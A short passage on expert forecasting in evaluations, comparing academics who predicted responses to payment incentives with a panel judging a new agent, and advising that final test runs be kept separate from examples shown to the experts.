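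The academics had advantages that a panel judging a new agent may lack. They had seen the results for some of the incentives before making their forecasts, and they could draw on a large body of earlier research on how people respond to payment. An evaluator can similarly help the experts by showing them results from a few related tasks, as long as she keeps the runs for the final test separate.
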